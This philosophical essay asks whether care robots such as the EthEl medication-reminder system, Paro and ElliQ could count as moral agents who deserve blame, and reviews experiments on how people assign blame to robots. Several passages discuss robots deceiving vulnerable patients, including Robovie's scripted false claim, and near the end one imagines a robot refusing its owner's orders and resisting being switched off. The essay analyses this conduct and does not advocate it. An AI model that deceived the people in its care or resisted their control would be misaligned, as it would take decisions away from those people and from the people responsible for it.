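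Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay by the philosopher Zac Cogley, sets out his argument as follows:

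1. The programmers are not responsible if they took reasonable care and gave warning that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, because it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
2. The commanding officer is not responsible, because his orders did not fully determine what the aircraft attacked.
3. The aircraft is not responsible, because whatever is responsible must be a fitting target of punishment, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
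4. So nobody is responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow accepted that we could frustrate a machine's goals by confining or destroying it. But he thought punishment requires suffering that matters to us morally, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if we later found out it was innocent. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, sending it into battle would put another being at risk and defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers.

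That last point is weaker in a hospital, where a robot that could suffer might work the night shift without suffering much. Sparrow's claim about punishment applies to both nurses and soldiers, but it ties blame too closely to punishment. We blame the dead, though nobody can punish them, and we blame friends for forgetting our birthdays without thinking they should suffer for it.

Stahl had already proposed a way round these difficulties. He granted that computers do not meet the usual conditions for responsibility, since they have no intentions or freedom and cannot fear punishment. But he thought people ascribe responsibility for a social purpose, mainly to discourage harmful behaviour through sanctions. We can therefore treat a computer as responsible, whatever is going on inside it, if doing so would serve this purpose. He called this "quasi-responsibility".

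Stahl's example was the planning software of a multinational company. The software might be the product of centuries of human labour and adapt in unpredictable ways, so that nobody could trace a harmful decision to one person. We could then blame the software, make it financially liable or "sentence it to death" by banning its use. He admitted that such sanctions would eventually fall on people. He insisted that quasi-responsibility should not excuse them, but left open how to divide responsibility between them and the machine.

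Stahl's quasi-responsibility gives a clear meaning to holding a machine responsible, and it may be useful. But it cannot show that a robot grasps a duty, because a lift could be quasi-responsible too. An inspector who takes a dangerous lift out of service imposes much the same sanction as a ban on the planning software, and the lift need not understand why.

Cogley made the stronger claim that some future robots could deserve blame. He observed that human guilt partly serves to correct our errors when other people criticise us. He argued that robots working among people will make moral mistakes that fixed rules cannot prevent, so they will need something similar, which he called "machine guilt". A robot has machine guilt if it can represent that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and if this changes how it evaluates its future options. It need not feel pain. Cogley held that we blame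 people partly to mark what they did as wrong and partly to get them to acknowledge it. He concluded that a robot could deserve blame within its own field of work if it had machine guilt and could tell its critics how it was changing.

He conceded that if nothing can harm a robot, nothing we do to it is strictly punishment. He used the term "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot to condemn what it did. He thought this could still restore trust and teach the robot and others not to repeat the act, which are among the reasons we give for punishing people. If we objected that only pain would satisfy us, he would take that as a reason to question our motives for punishing people.

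Cogley assumes part of what he needed to show. Blame can mark a robot's action as wrong only if the robot can do wrong, and correcting errors does not prove that it can. A spam filter also changes when a user reports a misfiled message. His point about acknowledgement is better, because a robot that could admit a fault and explain what it would do differently would be giving reasons and might make amends. At the end of The Gradient essay, Cogley allowed that engineers could build robots that corrected themselves as soon as someone told them they had done wrong, so nobody would need to punish them. This would surely be the better design for a robot nurse. It would also answer the practical part of Hakli and Mäkelä's question, since we would hold the robot to account by criticising it and expecting a reply.

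### Arkin's complaint and the guard dog

Even if we can hold robots to account, it might be a bad idea. In a 2007 technical report for the US Army Research Office, Arkin complained that the view "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment". Sullins answered this complaint in his revised article.

Sullins answered that machines we recognise as our moral equals are some way off, but we must watch how robots develop and grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. Until then, his guard-dog rule applies, and most of the blame stays with owners and operators. Almost all of this reply was already in the 2006 article, so he did not devise it for Arkin.

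For existing machines, Arkin gets most of what he wanted from the guard-dog rule. If a security robot breaks a trespasser's arm, we should look first at the firm that put it on patrol. But Sullins assigned owners and operators only most of the praise or blame. He did not say whether the rest belongs to the programmers, who correspond to the dog's trainers, or to the robot, and Arkin's complication arises again if the robot has any share.

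A better answer to Arkin is that blame is not a fixed quantity, so blaming a robot need not mean blaming people less. If two nurses agree to ignore a patient's bell all night, each may be as much to blame as if she had ignored it alone. Likewise, a hospital that carelessly bought a negligent robot could deserve as much blame even if the robot also deserved some. In practice, managers might blame the robot to protect themselves, which is a good reason to keep holding owners and operators to account even after a robot has passed all three tests.

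Sometimes nobody will be to blame for harm a robot causes, and that may be acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whom Cogley discusses, compare autonomous weapons to bridges. If engineers properly design a bridge to survive a storm that comes once in 500 years, and a much rarer storm destroys it, the collapse may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think that armies may use autonomous weapons if these pose less risk to non-combatants than human soldiers would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Cogley objects that the same reasoning would excuse a well-trained soldier who commits a war crime. He is right about the soldier, who can choose not to commit the crime. But if a robot has no more choice than a bridge, the comparison seems fair, and an unforeseeable malfunction in a robot nurse could be an accident for which nobody is to blame.

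### Doing wrong without being to blame

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler separates two kinds of moral agent that are usually treated as one. A "deontic" moral agent can act wrongly. A "responsible" moral agent is a deontic agent whom others can also hold accountable. Some deontic agents are not responsible. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, but we do not hold her accountable as we would an adult. Semler also mentions Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a cognitive impairment who kills without meaning to and has some idea that he has done wrong.

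A deontic agent must have moral concepts and be able to act intentionally, which for Semler (2025) requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. A lion has no moral concepts, so it does nothing wrong when it kills a gazelle. A responsible agent must also respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter. A psychopath may know that an act is wrong without seeing this as a reason to avoid it, in which case he is a deontic agent but not a responsible one. Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of these four capacities requires consciousness.

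One might object that children are responsible, but to a lesser degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but whether something's actions can sensibly be judged right or wrong does not. Semler adds that we already separate wrongness from responsibility when we judge single actions. A man coerced into stealing his colleague's dog has done wrong, but we may not hold him responsible. This is weak evidence by itself, because the man is responsible for what he does on other days. The example of the psychopath is more convincing, because we might say that a child did wrong only to teach her, but we also say that psychopaths do wrong, and we do not expect to teach them.

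Semler points out that Hakli and Mäkelä's argument applies only to responsible agents, and the same seems true of Sparrow's. Even if both arguments succeed, a robot might be able to do wrong, and this could create a gap in responsibility. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it walks off with the money, the giraffe has wronged nobody, and we can blame the manager. But if an official put a child in charge of welfare payments and the child distributed them unfairly, the child would do something wrong for which nobody was accountable. The official would be accountable only for appointing the child. A robot nurse that was a deontic agent would be in the child's position. The guard-dog rule would let us blame the hospital for using the robot, but nobody would be accountable for the neglect itself.

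Sullins wanted his tests to identify responsible agents, since he wrote of demanding from such agents responsibilities equivalent to those of capable adults. His wording, however, comes closer to identifying deontic agents. A robot that passes the intention test appears to act for a purpose, and one that passes the responsibility test appears to have the concept of a duty. Because the apparent belief in that duty must motivate the robot, it must also respond to at least one kind of moral reason. But it could pass without understanding why the duty matters, as the child with the hamster might. Sullins required more only in describing his robot nurse, which understands its role in the health care system.

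Semler would not accept even that the tests identify deontic agents, because Semler requires real mental states as well as moral behaviour, whereas Sullins accepted apparent ones. On Semler's view, a robot could pass every test and still be incapable of doing wrong.

Sullins may have been right, though, not to demand much understanding. Semler discusses Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, an escaped slave, while believing that he ought to turn him in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that Huck is responding to the features that make his action right, even though he could not name them. Semler agrees that Huck responds to moral reasons but thinks he does not understand them well enough to deserve praise. Most readers would give Huck some credit. If they are right, a robot nurse might also deserve some credit for shielding a patient from a cruel relative, even if it could not explain why it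 did so.

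## Would a robot that cares for the elderly pass?

Sullins compares his imagined robot to a human nurse with the same duties, which could mean the same tasks or the same obligations. If he means tasks, the comparison doesn't show that the robot is a moral agent, because a hoist does one of a nurse's tasks when it lifts a patient and is not a moral agent. If he means obligations, the argument is circular, because a machine with a nurse's obligations would be a moral agent by definition. On either reading, the argument depends entirely on the three tests, though the comparison does show what a robot would have to do to pass them.

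### What a list of tasks leaves out

Care ethics approaches morality through the relationships between people who depend on one another. Joan Tronto, one of its best-known theorists, distinguished four elements of care: noticing that someone needs help, taking responsibility for the need, meeting it competently, and paying attention to how the person responds. A hoist can lift an elderly man competently, but a nurse who lifts him may also notice that he is lighter than last month and that he winces when she touches his hip. Nobody told her to weigh him or examine his hip, yet if she noticed these things and kept quiet, his daughter could reasonably ask her why.

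Reminding and monitoring also raise moral questions. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson discuss a system that watches an elderly woman and promises to tell her when her favourite programme is on. The watching seems to violate her privacy, and the system may be unable to judge when something else matters more than its promise. In *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) describe tensions that can arise between older people, their professional carers, and their friends and relatives when a robot monitors someone at home. If a robot sees that a woman has started drinking in the mornings, should it tell her son? A human carer would have to work out who was entitled to know, and the woman could demand that the carer justify the decision.

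### One refusal, hour by hour

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to give a machine some of this judgement. They designed EthEl ("ethical elder care") to decide when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to report that she had refused it. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes how they programmed EthEl's ethical principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. As far as they knew, Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

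The robot weighs three duties: to do the patient good, to prevent harm to her, and to respect her autonomy. Autonomy here means the patient's right to decide for herself, not the autonomy in Sullins's test. The Andersons treat all three as prima facie duties, meaning each normally binds the robot but another can override it. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the full harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The program uses these figures to score each option on each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction), and updates the scores as time passes.

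The Andersons had a program learn the rule for weighing the duties from cases in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept her decision or try again to change her mind. The program learned from four cases on which ethicists agreed, and the resulting rule matched the ethicists' answer in the remaining fourteen.

Comstock and Lucas, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, illustrate the scoring with Edith, a patient who has not taken her pill. They score each option for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, then add up the scores and choose the option with the higher total. After an hour the delay has done Edith no harm. Reminding her then scores (0, 0, −1), because it would show mild disrespect for her wishes, and waiting scores (0, 0, 2). By the fourth time step the threat to her is considerable, and by the sixth a reminder has the highest possible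 scores for preventing harm and doing good. They give no later scores for waiting, so the table shows two possibilities, with each time step taken as an hour.

| Hours since the dose was due | Scores for reminding | Total for reminding | Total for waiting, if its scores stay the same | Total for waiting, if its scores fall as fast as those for reminding rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
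| 4 | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 2 | −2 |

The Andersons' program lowers the scores for waiting as the danger grows, so EthEl might remind Edith by the fourth hour. If those scores stayed the same, it would leave her alone at four hours and remind her at six. If she refused again after the reminder, EthEl would choose between accepting her decision and e-mailing the doctor. It would e-mail only if Edith could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, which might never happen with a vitamin tablet.

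The Andersons' own program subtracts one option's scores from the other's, duty by duty, rather than adding them up, and checks whether the differences satisfy the rule it learned. This can change the result, because the rule gives some duties more weight than others. As Comstock and Lucas quote it, a health worker should challenge a decision that "isn't fully autonomous" if accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good. Preventing a little harm can therefore justify challenging Edith when providing a little extra benefit cannot, whereas a simple sum would treat the two alike.

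The Scientific American version of the rule is more intrusive. It lets the robot challenge even a fully autonomous refusal in order to prevent harm, although the Andersons assume the patient is a competent adult. A woman who had read about her pill's side effects and decided against it could fairly complain if the robot e-mailed her doctor every day. Under the rule that Comstock and Lucas quote, the robot should leave her alone, as a good nurse probably would after making sure she understood the risk.

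The Andersons later gave the robot seven duties and six possible actions. Anderson and Anderson (2017) show how each action scored on these duties at a moment when reminding the patient was the ethically preferable action. The table below leaves out three duties (minimising harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility) because every action scored zero on them.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy |
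|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores for charging, reminding and seeking a task each add up to −1, so a robot that summed its scores would have no basis for choosing among them. A robot using the learned principle chooses reminding. Notifying the overseer counts as a more serious violation of the patient's autonomy than warning her, which seems right, since a warning involves only her and the robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) put a system of this kind into both a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They thought people were more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another.

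### Applying the three tests to EthEl

EthEl easily passes the autonomy test. The doctor enters some figures beforehand, but nobody controls the robot while it decides whether to interrupt Edith. Its autonomy is very narrow because it has only a few options, but Sullins set no minimum scope for autonomy.

EthEl probably fails the intention test. Anyone with the doctor's figures, the scores and the learned rule could work out when the next reminder was due without assuming, as a visitor might, that EthEl wants Edith to get better. That assumption would also lead to worse predictions. If EthEl wanted Edith to get better, it would matter why Edith was refusing. Edith might have taken a pill from her handbag an hour earlier, or the last one might have made her sick. The doctor's figures include neither fact, so EthEl would keep reminding her unless someone changed the figures.

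Sullins would want us to judge EthEl at the level at which it interacts with Edith, who cannot see the table. Even without it, she might notice after a few weeks that the robot pesters her sooner about her heart tablets than about her vitamins, and that her reasons make no difference. She could then explain its behaviour more simply, and predict it better, than by assuming that it cares about her.

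We need only the numbers in the table and the rule to explain what EthEl does. A defender of EthEl could object that the table is full of moral words, so explaining the robot's behaviour by the table still means explaining it by the robot's duties. We need those words to explain why the Andersons and the ethicists favoured some actions over others, but the robot would behave in exactly the same way if an engineer renamed the columns A to G.

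EthEl could still believe it has a duty. The belief might consist in those numbers, just as a nurse's belief presumably consists in something in her brain. But Sullins asked whether we can make sense of the robot's behaviour *only* by ascribing the belief to it, and we can also explain that behaviour by reading the table, which we have no equivalent of for a nurse.

The Andersons wanted EthEl's principle to be readable so that the robot could cite it when asked to justify its actions. This is sensible for a machine that hands out medicine, and few families would prefer a robot whose workings nobody could read. Such a robot might nevertheless do better on Sullins's tests.

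EthEl also comes closer to passing the responsibility test than a pill timer does, because it sometimes puts Edith's safety before her wishes and fetches help when it is needed. In the typical day the Andersons imagined for a full version of EthEl, the robot interrupts its rounds to find a nurse for a resident in distress, but its part ends there. A human nurse who reported Edith's refusal would look in on her afterwards and ask the next morning whether the doctor had come. If EthEl missed a reminder because its battery had run down, nothing in the design the Andersons describe would lead it to admit this to Edith or make it up to her.

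Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, found three faults in the Andersons' system. It relied on the judgement of ethicists instead of the people in care and those around them. It left out relevant values such as dignity and privacy, and did not separate physical health from mental well-being. It also applied its rules rigidly, without regard to what each patient cared about. Misselhorn proposed a robot that would ask its user to choose between options in imagined situations, build a profile of her values from the answers, and keep adjusting it. If she valued independence and worried little about accidents, the robot would intervene less obtrusively when she had not moved for a while.

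A robot like this would be more attentive than EthEl, and most patients would probably find it easier to live with. But it would not do much better on the responsibility test if its designers could still predict its behaviour from the profile.

The Andersons would not be disappointed by these results. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they say that their machines are not full ethical agents, because the machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They consider this an advantage, because they do not want machines that can act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its bad behaviour.

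### A robot seal and a remote nurse

Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, has no table of duties. The Prindle Institute explains that when a patient strokes Paro, it does whatever it did just before more often, so it gradually comes to behave in the way she finds most soothing. Paro is particularly effective at giving psychological relief to people with dementia, and it lacks the unpredictability of a live animal.

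Paro passes the autonomy test, since stroking a robot influences it without directly controlling it, but it fails the tests of intentionality and responsibility. The effect of a patient's stroking explains why Paro keeps doing what she likes, even though she may say that it loves her. Paro also has no role that carries duties. Nobody expects it to notice that a patient hasn't eaten her lunch, and if she goes hungry, her family will complain to the staff. Paro may do her more good than EthEl would, but doing someone good is not enough to make a thing a moral agent, since food also does people good and is not a moral agent.

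Sullins expected in 2006 that telerobotic nurses might soon exist. A nurse in an office across town could use one to talk to Edith, look at her swollen ankle and hand her a pill. Edith would find this robot far more perceptive than EthEl, because the nurse would accept a good reason for a refusal and ask about the ankle the next day. But the robot fails the autonomy test while the nurse controls it, because the attention and the sense of responsibility are the nurse's.

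A robot under shared control is harder to classify. It might work alone at night and call a remote operator when a patient has refused her medicine twice. Once the operator takes over, the operator makes the decisions, but the robot chose when to call. If it waited until the patient had collapsed, the operator had no chance to prevent the collapse. The autonomy test would make more sense applied to each decision than to the robot as a whole.

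An operator can also have little control in practice. If she supervises forty robots and clicks to approve every action they suggest, she gives the final approval each time, but the robots make most of the real decisions. A care home could describe the robots as remotely operated and so blame her for mistakes that she had about two seconds to catch.

### What care robots decide for themselves

Commercial care robots have mostly lacked anything like EthEl's table. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence of ethical reasoning abilities in the eldercare robots on sale. Newer products can do more by themselves, but their decisions are still narrow. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a talking companion for older people at home. ElliQ can track a user's medicines by itself, notify a caregiver if the user is unwell, and offer to set up a phone or video call.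 It cannot access or manage the user's financial data, even if the user asks.

ElliQ passes the autonomy test when it tracks medicines, since nobody is operating it. When a user is ill, it alerts a human caregiver, much as EthEl does, and the caregiver has to decide what to do. A good nurse could look after a patient's bank card but refuses to on principle. ElliQ does not manage money because it has no access to the accounts, so this limit reflects the judgement of the company that set it, not any responsibility that ElliQ accepts.

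The decisions would be harder for a robot caring for someone whose mind was failing. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal in ageing that affects nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over. These robots would need ethical guidance functions to help with tasks such as medication reminders and safety checks. The Andersons assumed a competent patient, but a person with mild cognitive impairment may be competent in the morning and confused by the evening. A robot that could not tell the difference would either override a refusal the person was competent to make or accept without question one made in confusion.

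### Objections from the ethics of care

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs. On their view, a machine can only simulate concern, so a patient who takes comfort from it is mistaken about her situation. They think it is wrong to offer her simulated concern in place of human company, even if she enjoys it.

The objection is awkward for Sullins because he counts merely apparent beliefs as sufficient. A robot could seemingly pass his intention and responsibility tests through exactly the kind of pretence that the Sparrows call deception.

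However, a robot would not have to pretend to be fond of anyone to pass. A robot nurse could tell Edith that it had no feelings and still notice her ankle, listen to her reasons, and come back when it had promised to. Similarly, a human nurse may feel nothing for her patients at the end of a double shift, and we don't accuse her of deceiving them if she smiles while she looks after them properly. The Sparrows could answer that she is at least capable of concern. That is true, but it is a reason to want human nurses as well as robots, and it does not show that the robot deceives a patient who knows what it is.

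The charge of deception is much stronger when the patient does not know that the robot is a machine. Someone with advanced dementia may believe that Paro is alive, while the staff who put it in her lap know that it isn't. Her comfort is real, and correcting her might only upset her, so the deception may be worth permitting. But that decision belongs to her carers and family, because Paro cannot tell her that it is a machine. The objection mostly doesn't apply to remote nursing, because the concern Edith hears in the robot's voice may be the operator's own.

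There is some evidence about what people think of robots that deceive vulnerable people. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot helping an older adult to sort pills and a robot playing a game with a child. When the person sorting pills was performing badly, the ordinary adults were cautious about deception in their choices, as were the experts when they applied most of the ethical theories. This is unsurprising, because a lie about pills could put someone in hospital. The survey is weaker evidence about whether people would object to a robot with a kind voice.

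Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012) worried about a wider range of harms, including social isolation, deception, and the loss of dignity and privacy. Most of these could occur whether or not the robot was a moral agent. A robot nurse could pass all of Sullins's tests and still leave Edith lonelier, because her son might visit less often once he felt that she was well cared for. Despite these worries, the Sharkeys thought that robots introduced with foresight and careful guidelines could make old people less dependent and give them more opportunities for social contact.

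They also asked how much control an elderly person should have over her robot, and a robot that is a moral agent might leave her with less. Edith can switch off a pill timer that annoys her. A robot that was her moral equal could refuse an order, as a nurse might refuse to hand over a second sleeping pill. By Sullins's account, she would also need a good reason to switch it off, so she might prefer a less capable machine in her own home.

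Aimee van Wynsberghe holds that care robots work among human caregivers, who remain responsible. She and Scott Robbins later distinguished being in a morally charged situation from being "delegated a moral role". Their example, according to Poulsen and colleagues, was Corti, a system that advises a person on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. A great deal may depend on Corti's advice, but the person makes the final decision.

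The machine ethicist Adam Poulsen compared today's care robots to therapy dogs, which have a moral role but cannot reason about it. He thought this was a defect in the robots. A robot that could not work out that an elderly man needed company might leave him isolated without anyone having intended it. Poulsen wanted care robots to make ethical decisions based on each user's values, but only in predetermined situations. This would improve the care they give but would not make them blameworthy.

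Van Wynsberghe seems right about EthEl, Paro and ElliQ, and Sullins would agree, since none of them resembles his robot nurse. Van Wynsberghe and Sullins would disagree about a future robot that passed every test. Even for present machines, though, declaring the caregivers responsible is not enough. A nurse can be responsible for a robot's work only if she has time to check it and the authority to overrule the robot. If her employer gives her neither, most of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

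### Using a lesser machine as a nurse

A care home could use EthEl as if it were a full moral agent, which Sullins warned against. In one scenario, the manager buys several of the robots and stops employing a night nurse because the robots deal with refusals. At two in the morning, Edith refuses her heart tablet for the third time. The robot e-mails her doctor and returns to its charger, but the doctor is asleep, and by breakfast Edith is seriously ill.

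The manager may tell Edith's son that the robot failed to look after her. But the robot did everything its principle required. That principle depended on somebody reading the e-mail, and the manager had removed the person who would have read it. He might not see this, because he had come to think of the robot as a member of staff who had taken over the nurse's duties, when it had taken over only some of her tasks.

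Asaro expected people to be strongly tempted to treat robots as moral agents too early, which could let them avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. On the continuum he proposed, a robot has "moral intelligence" once people have built an ethical system into it, so that it can assign values to outcomes or follow principles. EthEl fits this description well. Asaro did not think such a robot was a full moral agent yet, even if it could also learn new ethical lessons.

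Edith's son would do better to ask who made each decision. If the doctor had entered twelve hours for a danger that began after four, she would be at fault. If the figures had been right but the learned rule had given Edith's wishes too much weight, he should complain to the designers. In fact both were sound, so he should ask the manager why nobody was awake to receive the message.

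## How readily do people see intention and blame in robots?

Edith's son may blame the robot anyway. That matters because Sullins's tests for intention and responsibility both depend on what observers have to assume about a robot. If people will see a purpose or a sense of duty in almost any machine with a face, those machines will seem to pass both tests.

Psychologists have studied this by showing people photographs of robots, telling them stories about robots, and having them interact with robots in a laboratory. The best-known experiments predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so people who now talk to machines every day might respond differently.

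### Explaining iCub

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub. Each story had three photographs of iCub doing something simple, such as grasping an object or turning its head. Below the photographs were a mechanical explanation and a mental one, and participants moved a slider towards the one they found more plausible. *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot?*, from the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia, gives examples from related work. A mental explanation might be that iCub wants to draw something, and a mechanical one that it "optimizes grip for small objects".

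A score of 0 meant a completely mechanical explanation and 100 a completely mental one, and the slider started at 50. The average was 40.73, so participants slightly preferred mechanical explanations. Marchesi and colleagues emphasised that this was significantly above 0, but the average could only have been 0 if everybody had moved the slider fully to the mechanical end for every story. More interestingly, people tended to choose one explanation or the other instead of staying near the middle. Of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 27 preferred mental explanations overall.

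Average scores also varied widely between stories, from about 10 to about 78. Eight of the nine stories that averaged above 50 showed iCub with one person. The 11 stories with one person averaged 54, while the 21 that showed iCub alone averaged 35. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that social and solitary stories did not differ, but they had tested whether answers to stories with the same number of people were correlated, not whether the averages were the same. The stories differed in other ways too, so the presence of a person may not explain the higher scores.

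Other research, though, makes it plausible that people more readily see a mind in a robot that works among them. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. This pattern seemed to depend partly on whether the machine behaved socially. Patients may therefore be more likely to see a mind in a care robot, which spends its working day with people, than in a robot that sorts parcels.

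Thellman and colleagues found that the result also depends on the observer's age and motivation. Researchers at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia predicted people's bias towards seeing intentions in the iCub robot from their brain activity at rest. If Sullins had relied only on observers' judgments, the same robot could meet his criteria for one observer but not another.

These results don't show that iCub would pass the intention test, because wanting to draw something is not a purpose to do good or harm. Participants also had to choose between two explanations that the researchers had written, so someone who preferred the mental one might not have needed it to make sense of the robot. Marchesi and colleagues tried replacing iCub with a human for comparison, but participants found the task very strange, and the person came across as robotic. This suggests a real difference between the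 cases, since we hardly ever have a usable mechanical explanation of what another person does, whereas participants had one for iCub and usually preferred it.

### The robot that withheld a prize

People can stay detached more easily from a photograph than from a robot that has just cheated them. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The students chatted with it and then played a game in which they could win $20 by finding seven items within two minutes. The researchers made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie always announced that the player had found only five.

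When students objected, Robovie gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that," Time reported. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). The researchers then interviewed each student for 50 minutes and also asked about a person who did the same thing and a vending machine that failed to give change. The students held Robovie less accountable than the person but more accountable than the vending machine.

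The table combines the main result with figures from Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*.

| What students believed about Robovie | Share of students |
|---|---|
| It could think | About 75% |
| It could be forgiven for a transgression | About 75% |
| It was morally accountable to some degree | 65% |
| It was conscious | 50% |
| It had emotions | About 30% |

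At least six of the forty students must have held Robovie accountable without believing it was conscious, and about fourteen without believing it had emotions. These students seem to agree with Sullins that something can be responsible without an inner life like ours.

They would have a problem if they also agreed with Sparrow that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. A student who thought Robovie felt nothing might still want the researchers to scrap it for cheating her, while admitting that scrapping it would not really punish it. She would then want a punishment she thought impossible, though she would not be contradicting herself, since wanting to do something to a wrongdoer is different from believing it will work.

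More students thought Robovie could be forgiven than thought it was accountable, which is odd because we normally forgive people only for things they are responsible for. Perhaps some students were imagining a future transgression that would be Robovie's fault. Others may have meant only that they would not stay angry with it, as someone might forgive a car for breaking down.

However, Robovie was a telerobot. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) explains that the researchers controlled its speech and movements from another location without telling the students. Robovie therefore failed the autonomy test. The students who called it a liar were only half right, because it was the researchers who were deceiving them. No student was forced to attribute a dishonest intention to the robot, since a hidden operator following a script explains everything it did, and a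 student might have discovered this by asking to see behind the wall.

The script also had Robovie claim responsibility for its decision, and students who held it accountable may have done so partly because they believed this claim. A person who says she is responsible for a decision usually invites complaints and usually expects to face consequences if she was wrong, but Robovie's statement did not commit it to anything. This is another reason to give little weight to a robot's claims about its duties until its behaviour supports them.

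### A robot and a person in the same situation

Some researchers compare robots with humans more directly by changing only who acts in a story. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. According to Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants thought it less wrong for an artificial agent than for a human to divert the trolley, and they blamed the artificial agent more than the human for failing to save the larger number.

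People seem to apply different moral rules to robots than to humans, perhaps because they expect a machine to decide by the number of lives at stake, without hesitating. This complicates Sullins's comparison between a robot nurse and a human one, because patients who attributed duties to both might not attribute the same ones. They might expect the robot to leave a frightened man at once to help two people who had fallen, but forgive a human nurse for staying with him.

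A more human appearance does not always lead to more blame. In a later trolley experiment, Malle and colleagues compared a human with a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot with wheels and arms, and an AI in a box. Participants judged the actions of all four equally wrong, but they blamed the two less human-looking machines more than the human for failing to save the larger number of people. They blamed the humanoid about as much as the human. Across several experiments, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent.

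People who blame robots seem to reason about them much as they reason about humans. Voiklis and colleagues found that participants justified blaming a human or a robot by referring to the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. Van der Woerdt and Haselager found that people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail from lack of effort than from lack of ability. A patient, for example, might be angrier with a robot that ignored her bell than with one that heard it but could not come because of a broken wheel.

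### Did Jarvis know about the poison?

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people blame robots because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. They had 513 people read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that "can make its own decisions". The story stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. In the end, either many people became seriously ill during a dry season, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

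Participants thought that what Jarvis did was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They judged it much more wrong, and blamed Jarvis much more, if Jarvis knew about the pollution. They generally attributed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the person and the company, but blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions.

Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people were speaking only figuratively when they said the robot knew something. Participants rated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" in inverted commas, had information about it, or was aware of it. If they were speaking figuratively, they should have favoured the more cautious wordings more strongly for the robot than for the human or the company. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really do attribute knowledge to robots.

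This conclusion is too strong. In the versions where participants agreed that the robot knew, the story had already stated that it did. A reader of a novel about a talking rabbit will agree that the rabbit knows the way home, without wanting to put "knows" in inverted commas, but she need not believe that rabbits can know such things. The experiment shows that people can easily follow a story in which a robot has a guilty mind, but not that they would attribute one to a robot from its behaviour alone, which is what Sullins asked.

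Participants also distinguished knowing about harm from wanting it. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, they disagreed on average that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, and this was equally true whether Jarvis was a human or a robot. Like the factory owner who poisons a river, both could pass the intention test only on Sullins's looser wording, which asks whether harmful actions seem deliberate. That wording is a much better fit for how participants assigned blame.

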